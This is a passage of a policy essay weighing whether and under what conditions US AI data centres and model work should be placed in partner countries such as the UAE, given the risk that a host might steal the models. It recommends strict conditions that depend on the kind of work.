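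Others would allow building abroad under strict conditions. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that sharing computing power conditionally could lead to a "chips-for-peace-style" international system. Brookings doesn't consider the risks automatically unacceptable, and is trying to determine which work can go to which country and under what conditions. That may take months because it is still developing a framework for comparing them.

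This approach is hard to enforce. Conditions help only if someone inspects the site and is willing to stop the work after a breach, and both become harder when the data centre is earning money. The published terms for the UAE are a discouraging start because they approve companies rather than particular kinds of work.

A third group would treat data centres in trusted partner countries much like those at home. The July 2026 rule comes close to this for chips, and *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* (Arab News, 2026) describes the Gulf states as partners in the infrastructure behind AI. Supporters can point to the UAE's help in the war with Iran and to the harm that suspicion does to an alliance. The United States already shares some of its most sensitive intelligence with a few close allies.

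But in such arrangements the United States usually chooses which secrets to share. A host with covert access to a data centre could take whatever was there, including things the United States would never have agreed to share. Even if the current government can be trusted, some contractors or the next government may not be. Trust is a good reason to choose the UAE over a less friendly country, but it doesn't justify skipping the inspections.

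The most defensible policy seems to be to set strict conditions that depend on the kind of work. Open models and ordinary cloud services can run in many countries with normal commercial security. A recent closed model should run abroad only at a site that independent inspectors have approved for it, and few sites are likely to pass soon. Training and research on unreleased models should stay at home for now, unless delays at home become so long that even a serious risk of theft is worth taking.
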